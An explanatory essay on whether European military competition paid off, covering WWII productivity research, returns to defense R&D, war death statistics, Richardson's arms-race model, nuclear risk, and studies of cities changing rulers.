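The value of the prize is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what glory was worth to Louis XIV. A historian can always explain a war by saying that the king valued the prize highly enough. The cost of raising revenue is easier to check, and this part of the model has better support. Hoffman's comparisons show that European rulers collected far more per head than Chinese ones, although the figures for China and other places outside Europe are patchy.

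### From cannon to steam engines

Some military advances reached civilians. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way to bore cannon, and his methods soon produced the close-fitting cylinders that James Watt's steam engine needed. But it is hard to infer a general effect from such examples. The smiths, founders and lenders who supplied armies could have made other things, and nobody knows what they would have invented in peacetime. Eloranta raises this problem of crowding out when he calls the link Hoffman draws between military productivity and the Industrial Revolution hard to verify.

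The abstract of Hoffman's 2012 paper lists the Industrial Revolution, along with colonialism and the slave trade, among the consequences of Europe's military lead. But in his book, according to Heath, Hoffman concludes more cautiously that conquest did not generate the growth behind the Industrial Revolution. The institutions that let Britain wage war cheaply also helped its economy grow. On that account, a Britain with good institutions and fewer wars might have industrialized anyway.

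### American factories in the Second World War

Economists have much better data for the twentieth century. In the US private economy outside farming, total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labor and capital) grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than it did before or afterwards. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field 2008) uses this measure to argue against the view, held by many economists, that the war was a triumph of American production that set up the boom of the following decades.

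The result for manufacturing, where the benefits of war production ought to be greatest, is more striking. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, put TFP growth in manufacturing at 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and at −1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. He calculated it as

TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

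Manufacturing capital, including plants that the government built, grew by 6.75 percent a year. With a weight of 0.3, this alone should have raised output by about 2 percent a year, but output per hour of work hardly grew.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) compares 1941 with 1948 because economic data from the war years are poor. The year 1941 can be counted as peacetime because, by that December, the United States had done barely 5 percent of its defense spending for 1940–1945 and built only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would make. Field also found that manufacturing productivity fell 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, but he regards that figure as less certain.

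Field gives several reasons for the decline. Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and then switch back. Japan cut off supplies of natural rubber, German attacks disrupted oil shipments, and managers hoarded scarce materials, so production often stopped and started. Hugh Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025) recounts Field's comparison with Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 while it refitted its plants, and then recovered. American industry as a whole had to make a similar change twice within a few years.

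Those who think war raised productivity point out that the cost of each ship or bomber fell steeply as workers gained experience. Field accepts this but says productivity could still have declined overall. When a factory switched from B-24 bombers to B-29s, costs jumped and then began to fall again, so costs were falling at almost any given moment. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Whether productivity rose depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s, and no market price exists for comparing them because only the government bought them. Wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were constant.

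The economist Robert Gordon remains skeptical, but Field's conclusion about the long run doesn't depend on the disputed wartime figures. Most of what workers learned applied only to particular products, most of which the United States stopped making around the end of the war. Field's comparison with a world without the war is more open to doubt, because it assumes that manufacturing would have kept up the rapid growth of the 1930s, which may have been hard to sustain.

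Labor productivity in American manufacturing was also lower in 1919 than in 1914. The economists Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, whose work Field cites, found that the military buildups of the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Reagan years lowered manufacturing productivity at first.

Rockoff agrees with most of this, but names atomic energy as perhaps the most important exception, since wartime research there clearly affected the postwar economy. He also thinks the war may have given engineers more confidence and made companies more willing to pay for their work. To check, he counted the patents of his father, the chief chemist of a small rubber company, who had made the first American synthetic rubber tire in 1934. His father filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year from 1934 through 1941, 0.5 a year during the war and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff credits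 the company's growth for most of the increase and found no sign that specific wartime lessons led to the later patents, though the pattern would also fit a burst of confidence. Field answers that victory may also have made American leaders too confident, and contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the war in Vietnam.

### Wartime research

The case that war produced new technology is stronger for wartime research than for weapons production. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and firms to work on problems such as radar and the mass production of penicillin. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all OSRD-funded inventions and found that the funding created clusters of firms and inventors in the places around the country where the work was done. These places gained high-technology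 start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The funding also shifted American invention toward the fields that the OSRD had supported.

A cluster may grow by drawing scientists away from other places, so the local gains probably overstate the national ones. The finding is compatible with Field's because he measured how efficiently factories turned labor and capital into goods up to 1948, while Gross and Sampat followed the effects of research for a generation. The evidence of lasting benefit comes from the OSRD's spending, which was roughly half a billion dollars of the around 300 billion that the war cost the United States.

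The OSRD could in principle have issued its contracts in peacetime. Radar and penicillin research need laboratories, staff and money, none of which requires a war. But the war made the government willing to pay for applied research on a far larger scale than any earlier American government had. To estimate what war contributed, one has to know how much public research achieves by itself and whether governments would pay for it in peacetime.

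### Defense research and other public research

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether government research money adds to private research or replaces it. They used data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France. Simply comparing industries would be misleading, because governments may fund those already about to grow. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's funding from changes in the country's defense research budget, which tends to follow events abroad more than the prospects of particular industries. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 percent. Productivity also rose, and some of the benefit reached other countries.

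The study uses data on defense money, but its result is about public funding in general. Military budgets were useful mainly because they changed funding for reasons that had little to do with an industry's prospects. Firms responded to the money, and the method does not require a country to be at war.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens 2023, updated December 2025) separates defense research from other research. Fieldhouse and Mertens read the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large federal agencies. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to the state of the economy, and followed productivity for up to 15 years after each. When nondefense budgets rose enough to add 1 percent to the government's stock of research, business productivity rose by about 0.2 percent after 8 to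 15 years. They estimate that nondefense research returns 140 to 210 percent and accounts for at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth in American business.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defense research produced any lasting gain within 15 years. One reason they suggest is that the military often keeps its results secret. Another is that defense money goes mostly to developing and improving particular products, while other public research includes more basic science, much of it at universities. Private research rose after defense budgets increased but later fell back, which may be why Moretti and colleagues find a benefit and Fieldhouse and Mertens do not. The defense estimates from Fieldhouse and Mertens are also very imprecise, and they can't rule out benefits that take longer than 15 years to appear, so their evidence does not show that defense research is useless.

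Other recent estimates fall in between. Erken, Every and Remmen (2025), economists at the Dutch bank Rabobank, estimate that a 1 percent increase in defense research raises productivity by 0.06 to 0.1 percent, less than they find for other research. *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, a policy brief from SUERF, a European association of financial economists, also reports that public defense research increases private research spending, after long and variable delays. The effect is larger in countries that are already good at innovation, so a shared European buildup could widen their lead over weaker innovators.

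Antolin-Diaz and Surico's *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025) used 125 years of American data and found that military spending raised output for a long time because it moved public spending toward research. Increases in public research unconnected with war had the same kind of lasting effect. Government spending, including military buildups, reduced private innovation and investment in the short run before raising them later, according to *Defence spending fuels innovation but not how you think*, London Business School's summary of the work. The Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?*, which draws on the same findings, reports that spending on soldiers and conventional weapons did much less for growth than spending on research. A 2026 OECD working paper, *Fiscal and macroeconomic impacts of defence spending*, likewise expects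 lasting gains only where military spending expands what an economy can produce.

This work attributes most of the modern benefit to research money and very little to war itself. It cannot show what early modern rulers would have achieved with research budgets, because they had none, and their gunners learned mainly by fighting and preparing to fight. Nor does it prove that peaceful governments will spend as much on research as frightened ones.

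The American record gives some reason to doubt that governments will fund as much research without a rival. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, most of the extra money for nondefense research went to NASA, followed by medical research. The United States paid for the moon landings largely to beat the Soviet Union. Federal research spending fell after the late 1960s, mostly because Congress cut the budgets of NASA and the Department of Defense once Americans had landed on the moon and the main nuclear forces were in place. The rivalry raised research spending without a war between the two countries, and the spending shrank when the contest seemed less urgent.

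## How much did the wars and arms races cost?

By Hoffman's count, Europe's main powers were at war an average of 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, a share that fell to 23 percent between 1850 and 1900. Early modern governments spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on armies and navies, not counting payments on debts from earlier wars.

Deaths measure the harm done by war better than time spent at war does. The two world wars together lasted about ten years, but they killed far more people than the almost continuous wars of the sixteenth century. Death tolls are much less certain than the length of wars, though, and they depend heavily on whether one counts only the soldiers who died in battle.

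### Battle, hunger and disease

The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) took place mostly in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mainly German states. Wilson (2010) estimates in *The Thirty Years War* that about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died. The Empire lost at least a fifth of its people, a larger proportion than died in either world war. Other estimates of total deaths range from 4.5 to 8 million. According to History Revealed, the population took about 60 years to recover after the war.

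Few of these people died in battle. The demographer Boris Urlanis estimated that nearly 200,000 soldiers died in battle and about twice as many died of disease. His combined total is a third of Wilson's figure for soldiers, so even the military losses are uncertain. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, concluded that battle deaths explain no more than about 5 percent of the fall in Germany's population.

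To find out what the others died of, Outram sampled a catalogue of mass deaths that Gottfried Lammert published in 1890. For the war years, 64 percent of the 348 reports in the sample gave plague as the cause, 12 percent hunger and 3 percent military action. Hunger may have killed a larger share, because these percentages count each report equally, however many people died, and Lammert was mainly interested in epidemics.

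Plague and bad harvests struck Germany in peacetime too, so some of the victims would have died anyway. Outram used another scholar's simulations of ordinary epidemics and famines to roughly estimate what fifty years of peace would have brought. The results ranged from a 37 percent population loss to a 3 percent gain, with a midpoint of a 17 percent loss. The actual loss was around 40 percent in thirty years. The war therefore probably caused more than half of the loss, though the range is wide enough to allow a much smaller share. The timing also suggests that the war was to blame. In 1634, when reports of hunger peaked, Lammert described harvests as sufficient wherever there were no troops or mice. When imperial forces besieged the town of Hanau in 1635 and 1636, refugees crowded inside the walls and about a third of the population died.

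Estimates of the number of dead in the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815) range from about 3.5 to 6 million, more than half of them soldiers. Disease again killed more soldiers than the enemy did. The naval historian Michael Lewis estimated that enemy action caused about 6 percent of the British navy's deaths between 1793 and 1815, and that most of the rest came from disease and accidents.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists estimates of between 14.7 and 18.4 million deaths for the First World War. More than half of the dead were soldiers, and most military deaths now came from weapons. The influenza of 1918, which troop movements helped to spread, probably killed more people than the war, but counts of the war dead usually exclude its victims.

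Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 48 to 85 million deaths for the Second World War, with a middle estimate of 73 million. The Correlates of War project, the most widely used database of wars, records 16.6 million battle deaths, between a fifth and a third of the total. Most of the others who died were civilians, including about six million Jews whom Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered. By most estimates, two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although little of the fighting took place there.

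### Those who had no say

Rulers' subjects supplied the money and the men for these wars. Between 1621 and 1639 the Swedish crown conscripted 230 men from the village of Bygdeå, of whom 215 died or went missing and five came home crippled. Nobody had asked the villagers whether Sweden should fight in Germany, and they had little to gain from a Swedish victory.

People outside Europe had even less influence over Europe's wars. With better guns and ships, Europeans expanded their control from about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 to 84 percent in 1914, by Hoffman's figures. Slave traders forced around 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and nearly two million of them died on the way. European rivalry is not to blame for all of this. Old World diseases killed most of the indigenous Americans who died after 1492, and European traders bought most of their captives from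 African rulers and merchants, often in exchange for guns. But if better weapons count among the gains from competition, the losses should include the harm Europeans did with them.

Standard data on wars leave many of these deaths out. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes a nineteenth-century war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. As a result, *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) finds that the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. The list also shows China at peace until 1884, decades after Britain attacked it in the Opium Wars. A newer database, Project Mars, drops the recognition requirement and lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, compared with 95 in the older list. Estimates of L, the losses from interstate war and arming for it,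 are therefore too low if they rest on the older list, especially for the people whom Europeans conquered.

### Why the average war misleads

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, one of the first people to study wars statistically, found that most wars are small and a very few are enormous. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed about 2,100 times as many. A war that large makes the average a poor guide to the typical war. If 94 wars each killed 7,900 soldiers, adding the Second World War would raise the average from 7,900 to about 183,000.

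Richardson described war sizes with a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is

Pr(x) ∝ x^−α

where α measures how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars that kill at least ten times as many soldiers are only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset illustrates this with heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

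The average death toll of past wars is unrepresentative and probably also too low, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, scaling the deaths to today's population. A standard power law fitted to these deaths has an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed the data so that the limit of 7.2 billion deaths moved to infinity, fitted the distribution to the transformed data and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, this raised the average from 17.7 million deaths to 36.9 million. The ancient figures are often guesses, but the shape of the distribution barely changed when they varied the numbers or dropped some of the conflicts.

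Wars may become this large because they escalate. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's for wars between 1946 and 2008. The fighting often held steady, but a tenfold increase in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, while interstate wars remained at risk of getting worse. The evidence for interstate wars is thin because only 18 in the data lasted more than a year.

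According to the same paper, there have been 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of about 21,000. That comes to roughly 3.5 million battle deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars, so ending all wars between states would have prevented a little under half of the total. The civil war figure may be too high because, according to Spagat and colleagues, the database often counts deaths from other causes in such wars. The balance varied in earlier periods, and some of China's rebellions killed millions.

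### Have large wars become rarer?

No two great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945. Historians call this period the long peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker cited it as evidence that violence has declined. The statistical question is whether the risk of a large war has fallen or the world has been lucky.

Clauset tested this by looking at large interstate wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of the list. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. Of these histories, 62 percent had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an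 implausible explanation. If the risk is constant, any given century has a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly to soldiers as the Second World War.

Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend. In their data, the average wait between conflicts that killed at least five million people was 93 years, and the actual waits varied enormously, so several decades without one prove very little. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in his book *Only the Dead*. Assuming fifty wars per century, he calculated a 13 percent chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle, at least 70 million people (Mershon Center, *What's preventing the next world war?*, 2019). But he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended.

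There have been so few large wars that these tests have little power to detect a change. Clauset acknowledges that his data could hide a real fall in the risk, although he thinks a dramatic one would have been visible. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has published a review of Braumoeller's book. The review accepts that the rate of new conflicts has not fallen steadily since 1816, but calls his case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused".

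Spagat and colleagues think conventional war probably has declined. Using Project Mars data, they found that new wars began much less often after 1950. The result also held for wars above the median size, and became stronger when they divided deaths by world population. Clauset objects to dividing by world population because it assumes that a larger population in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. His objection makes sense if the question is whether the causes of war have changed. But measuring a person's risk of dying in a war requires deaths per head, which have fallen since the Second World War.

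Several statisticians have searched the record for a turning point without choosing one in advance. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård's best estimate was 1950, the year the Korean War began, according to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026). *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the long peace, but its method started from the assumption that 1914 and 1939 were likely turning points. Data on battle deaths may understate the decline. The medical historian Vincent Cirillo found that disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War, and battle-death data leave out most of these deaths. But doctors now save many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so some modern wars look smaller than they are.

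In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of Braumoeller's book, Reiter (2020) pointed out that the world had gone seventeen years without an interstate war, arguably excepting the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. This was the longest break since before Napoleon. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946. Most of them killed few people compared with the war in Ukraine. It also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, another record, and 13 of these caused more than 1,000 battle deaths that year. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, compared with 188,000 in 2024 according to PRIO. Of these, 94,700 died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 died in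 deliberate attacks on civilians, many of them in El Fasher, a Sudanese city that a paramilitary group captured during a civil war. The total is about 3 in every 100,000 people, a small fraction of the rate during the world wars, but a few years of data cannot settle an argument about trends over centuries.

### Arms races without war

States also pay for rivalry when they do not fight. In an arms race, rivals raise military spending or capability in response to each other. Richardson modeled one between two states that spend x and y on arms each year:

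dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that state's spending changes. The constant k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and the constant a measures how strongly the expense of its own arms holds it back. The term g stands for grievances or ambitions that make a state arm regardless of what its rival does. Richardson allowed the two states to have different constants, but here they are the same.

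Spending settles when neither side changes it any more. With x equal to y, this happens at

x = y = g / (a − k)

Let a be 1 and g be 10. If neither side reacted to the other (k = 0), each would spend 10 a year. With k at 0.5, each settles at 20, and with k at 0.9, each settles at 100. If k is 0.9 and both are spending 50, each wants to add 45 because of its rival, cut 50 because of the expense and add 10 because of its grievances, so each side's spending is rising by 5 a year. It stops rising at 100, where 90 − 100 + 10 is zero. Even without a war, the two states then spend 200 a year between them, compared with 20 if they ignored each other, and neither is any stronger relative to the other.

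When k is close to a, small changes in k have a large effect on spending. Reducing k from 0.9 to 0.8 halves each side's spending, from 100 to 50. Inspections or treaties that make each side slightly less nervous could therefore save a lot of money. If k is greater than a, spending never settles. With k at 1.1, two states that each spend 100 are raising their budgets by 20 a year, and the increases get larger.

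Richardson's equations closely matched the combined arms budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, but he had only a few years of data. He thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments do think, and they also arm because of internal politics or allies, so later researchers have had trouble finding the pattern in other budgets. The model also leaves out the possibility that weapons deter an attack, in which case the 200 would buy some safety. It does not count any useful technology that arms spending produces.

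World military spending reached 2,887 billion dollars in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). That was a rise of 2.9 percent after inflation, the eleventh annual rise in a row. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 percent of the total. American spending fell, but spending rose by 14 percent in Europe and 8.1 percent in Asia and Oceania. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian et al. 2026) puts the increase outside the United States at 9.2 percent. Europe's increase looks like a response to Russia's arms and its invasion of Ukraine, as Richardson would have expected, but European governments also had doubts about American protection, which a model of two rivals leaves out.

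According to SIPRI, military spending in 2025 was 2.5 percent of the world's output, 6.9 percent of government budgets and 352 dollars per person. The budget share is far below the 40 to 80 percent of early modern Europe, partly because governments now also pay for schools, pensions and health care.

### Nuclear weapons and the worst case

Before 1945, distance and simple weapons limited how many people one war could kill. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia. The deadliest conflict in their data, relative to population, took place in third-century China and killed an estimated 19 percent of humanity, though that estimate may be much too high. Nine states now have roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads between them.

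The explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Smoke from burning cities might then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Researchers led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Other scientists expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine smaller. If Xia's team is right, most of the victims would live in countries that took no part in the war.

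Nuclear weapons may also have made great-power war less likely. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War, which came close to a nuclear exchange, taught American and Soviet leaders to keep their rivalry within limits. But a nuclear war could kill so many people that the risk of war would have to fall very far to make up for it. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, each century would have a 43 percent chance of another war like the Second World War, with 73 million deaths. The expected loss would then be about 31 million lives per century. If a nuclear war would kill two billion people, its probability would have to be below about 1.6 percent per century for the expected loss to be smaller. Nobody can estimate that probability from the historical record, because no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war.

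## Did competition for territory pay for itself in Europe?

Europe's wars did most of their damage within a few decades, but a better government could benefit people for centuries. Rivalry among states may therefore have done more good than harm in the long run, if well-governed states took territory from badly governed ones. Tilly's theory can't settle this, because a state that grew stronger through war might have taxed its people more heavily without governing them better. In *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, Schönholzer and Weese (2022) tested the idea by following cities as they passed from one state to another. They found short-term losses and long-term gains, but also signs that many cities changed hands too often to benefit.

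### Cities that changed hands

Schönholzer and Weese used the Centennia Historical Atlas, which has ten maps of Europe's borders for every year from 1000 to 2003. The atlas is meant to show who actually controlled each place, so it has fewer states than Tilly counted, and only 20 to 50 held a city at any one time. They matched the maps for 1000 to 1850 with population estimates for 2,182 cities, for every century until 1700 and every fifty years after that. About four-fifths of the cities changed hands at least once, and 45 percent at least three times.

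To separate the damage of a takeover from the effect of the new ruler, they compared cities like Prague with cities like Nancy. The Habsburgs lost Prague during the Thirty Years' War but regained it within two years, so a change in government cannot explain the city's losses. France annexed Nancy, the capital of Lorraine, in 1634 and kept it for decades, so Nancy's later growth reflects both the disruption of the takeover and French rule. They used cities like Prague to estimate the disruption and attributed the remaining effect in cities like Nancy to the new state.

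A city was about 11 percent smaller in a period when it changed hands. If the old ruler was back in charge by the next population count, the city had no gain to offset the loss, which mostly faded over the next century or two. A city that stayed with a new state gained about as much as it had lost, and kept the gain. The loss was 16 percent when the two states were at war and 9 percent when they were not. Revolts may account for some of the peacetime losses, because the study counts a period as wartime only if the old and new rulers were fighting each other.

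Schönholzer gave larger figures in an essay for a general audience, Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* (2023), in which population falls by almost 30 percent and later rises by a lasting 20 percent. The difference comes mainly from the method. The larger figures come from event studies, which line cities up by the date of their first change of ruler and compare each one with its own size just before. The 2022 paper also reports a 29 percent drop using this method, but only among cities that changed hands in one or two periods. When cities that did so in three periods are included, the drop is 22 percent, perhaps because cities used to new rulers coped better. The 11 percent is an average over all cities and all changes. It also compares the bad periods with every other period, including some in which a city was still recovering from an earlier takeover, which makes the loss look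 smaller. In the paper's event studies, the estimated lasting gain ranges from about 16 to 24 percent, so the essay's 20 percent is near the middle.

In absolute numbers, the takeovers reduced the population of the cities in the event studies by about 2.5 million, and the new rulers added 1.6 million. Only the losses were temporary, so the gains could still outweigh them over several centuries. The 2.5 million includes people who moved away and births that didn't happen, as well as deaths.

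A conqueror might choose cities that were about to grow anyway, which would make its government look better than it was. Schönholzer and Weese found that cities had been growing at the same speed as others before they changed hands. The gains were also about the same when at least ten or twenty cities changed hands together, and a treaty on that scale had little to do with the prospects of any one of them. Cities that a new state took early in a period grew about twice as fast as those it took late, as one would expect if the new government was the cause. These are good checks, but the population counts are fifty or a hundred years apart, and much else could have happened to a city in between.

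### How good was each state?

Many of these states left few records, so Schönholzer and Weese inferred the quality of their governments from what happened to their cities. The method comes from labor economics. Researchers there follow workers who change jobs in order to separate what people earn because of their skills from what they earn because of their employer. Here the cities take the place of the workers, and the states take the place of the employers. The equation is

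log(population) = α + γ + ψ − cS

where α stands for a city's permanent advantages, such as a harbor, γ for events that affected the whole continent in that period, and ψ for the quality of the state in charge. S is 1 if the city changed hands during the period and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of changing hands. Suppose that a king takes several towns from a duke, and once they have recovered from the takeover they are all a tenth larger than before, while towns elsewhere have stayed the same size. The king's ψ is then about a tenth higher than the duke's.

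A state's "quality" here means only that its cities were larger than one would otherwise expect. It does appear related to how states governed. An extra ten years of parliamentary sessions per century went with quality (ψ) about 8 percent higher, and states that raised more tax and borrowed more cheaply also tended to score higher. But the parliamentary data cover only 26 states, mostly those that historians have studied well. They leave out Burgundy, where an assembly met every three years, and Novgorod, which had a fairly democratic government for its time. Larger powers absorbed both, and if cities in such vanished states did badly, adding them would weaken the case for parliaments.

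When a city passed from one state to another, the new state's quality was on average about 9 percent higher. Roughly half of this gain arose because later states were better than earlier ones, and the other half because better states took cities from worse ones that existed at the same time. The true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 17 percent.

Only the transfer of cities to better states resembles selection by conquest, and many of those transfers happened without conquest. In about three-quarters of the periods in which a city changed hands, the old and new rulers were not at war with each other. Cities also passed between states through inheritance, treaties and revolts, although a ruler may sign a treaty because he fears an invasion. The general improvement over time could have come from new states, or from old ones that copied their neighbors. So the share of these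 gains that depended on fighting, s in the earlier accounting, was probably well below half, but nobody has measured it.

Some of the benefit didn't require a better state. A new ruler added about 7 percent to a city's size in the period of the takeover, and nearly half of that effect remained after Schönholzer and Weese controlled for differences in state quality. They suggest that a change of government broke up the patronage networks around the old one. Works in Progress gives the example of Switzerland, where the short-lived Helvetic Republic of 1798 removed arrangements that had held back the towns, and the old order never fully returned. If that is the reason, peaceful reform might work as well as annexation. The estimate is only marginally significant, though.

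### Too little competition and too much

Schönholzer and Weese argue that a region can have either too little or too much competition for territory. In a simplified form of their model, competition changes the expected size of a city by

p × (q − c)

where p is the chance that a challenger takes the city, q is how much better the successful challenger is than the old ruler, and c is again the cost of the takeover. If the successful challengers would be much better but p is small, bad governments stay in power. If they are no better than the rulers they replace, q is zero and every takeover is a pure loss.

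Timing also matters, because c is temporary and q lasts as long as the new ruler does. Suppose a takeover reduces the population of a city of 10,000 by 11 percent in the century when it happens, and better rule by the new state raises it by 9 percent. The city has 9,800 people in the first century and 10,900 in the second. But if it changes hands again in the second century, and the newest ruler adds only another 2 percent, it has 10,000 instead. A city that changes hands every century suffers the loss each time and never benefits for long.

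The data fit this pattern loosely. In cities that had two rulers, the change brought an improvement of about 7 percent, but in cities that had five, each change brought only about 2 percent. The net benefit was largest, at nearly 10 percent per period, for cities that changed states twice. With three or more changes, the additional costs outweighed the additional gains. The estimates are too imprecise to identify the best number of changes.

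The results also vary widely by region. This table shows the average effect per period on a city's size, using figures from Schönholzer and Weese.

| Region | Cities | Gain from better states | Loss from changing hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland | 187 | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Northern Europe | 48 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Central Europe | 281 | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 406 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
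| France and the Low Countries | 474 | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Italy and southeastern Europe | 469 | −0.4% | 7.5% |
| Spain and Portugal | 316 | −1.1% | 5.2% |

The gain exceeds the loss in only two regions, which together contain about a tenth of the cities. This comparison understates the benefits of competition, because it leaves out later periods, when a city would still have had its better government. But cities in Italy and Spain didn't get better government, and they still suffered losses from the rivalry. The losses also grew over time. After 1700, a city lost about 7.6 percent when it changed hands, while moving to a new state brought an immediate gain of about 2.5 percent.

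Britain's large gain is hard to interpret. The atlas treats Britain as a new state after England's union with Scotland, so many English cities count as having switched states even though no foreign conqueror took and kept them. And if British towns began to grow for another reason in the eighteenth century, such as coal, the method would attribute that growth to the British state. Schönholzer and Weese reply that a Dutch invasion accompanied the revolution of 1688, which led to a different kind of English state. They also found that the quality of states still rose along the sequence of rulers when they left out British cities.

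These figures all leave out the countryside, although even in 1800 only about one European in ten lived in a city of more than 10,000 people. Most of the peasants who died of hunger and plague in the Thirty Years' War are therefore not counted as a cost. The study also misses some benefits, since fear of losing cities could lead a state to improve its government or copy a successful rival without any city changing hands. The essay in Works in Progress gives this copying a good deal of credit for Europe's growth, and parliaments spread from Spain to much of western Europe without one state conquering the others.

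### Higher incomes and larger towns without better government

War could also make people richer without improving any government. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth explain how in *Gifts of Mars* (2013). In a farming society the amount of land is roughly fixed, so each person produces less as the population grows. Suppose that output per person rises with the square root of land per person. If a war and its epidemics kill a third of the population, each survivor has 50 percent more land and produces 22 percent more, but the country as a whole produces 18 percent less.

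Normally, people who earned more would have more surviving children, and population growth would erase the gain within a few generations. Voigtländer and Voth argue that this didn't fully happen in Europe after the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the population in the mid-fourteenth century. The survivors earned more than they needed to live on, so rulers could tax them more heavily, and they spent most of the money on war. Armies carried plague, typhus and smallpox from region to region, raising the average death rate by as much as a third. More deaths kept land plentiful and incomes high, which paid for further wars. Armies did little lasting harm to farmland, so the survivors could soon use it again.

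Between 1300 and 1700, the share of people living in towns rose by 7.4 percentage points in the countries that fought more wars than average and by 2.8 points in the others. Income per person grew almost twice as fast in the more warlike countries between 1500 and 1700. But the income estimates are rough, and a correlation across so few countries can't show how much of the growth came from war. A related model, in *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (2012), reproduces the rise in European incomes up to 1700 without any improvement in technology.

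Voigtländer and Voth's theory depends on how quickly European populations grew when wages rose, and economists disagree about this. Koyama (2021) notes in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that although Europe had more wars than China, the most devastating wars before modern times were Chinese. Voigtländer and Voth can answer that a single catastrophe raises incomes only until the population recovers, whereas Europe's wars hardly ever stopped.

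Even if the theory is right, it is a bad argument for war. People in England had higher incomes but shorter lives, as life expectancy fell from about 40 years in 1580 to about 32 in 1700. A lower birth rate also leaves each person with more land, and western Europeans already had one because they married late and many never married. The mechanism no longer works, since land is a small part of a modern economy's wealth. None of the gain comes from discoveries made through competition, because it would occur even if nobody discovered anything.

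*Military Conflict and the Rise of Urban Europe* (Dincecco and Onorato, 2016) compares the locations of 847 battles, sieges and other land conflicts between 800 and 1799 with the populations of 676 cities. It divides Europe into squares 150 kilometers wide and finds that a city grew by 6 to 11 percentage points more after a century with a conflict in its square. Cities grew by an average of 22 percent per century, so by the lowest estimate war accounts for about a quarter of the growth.

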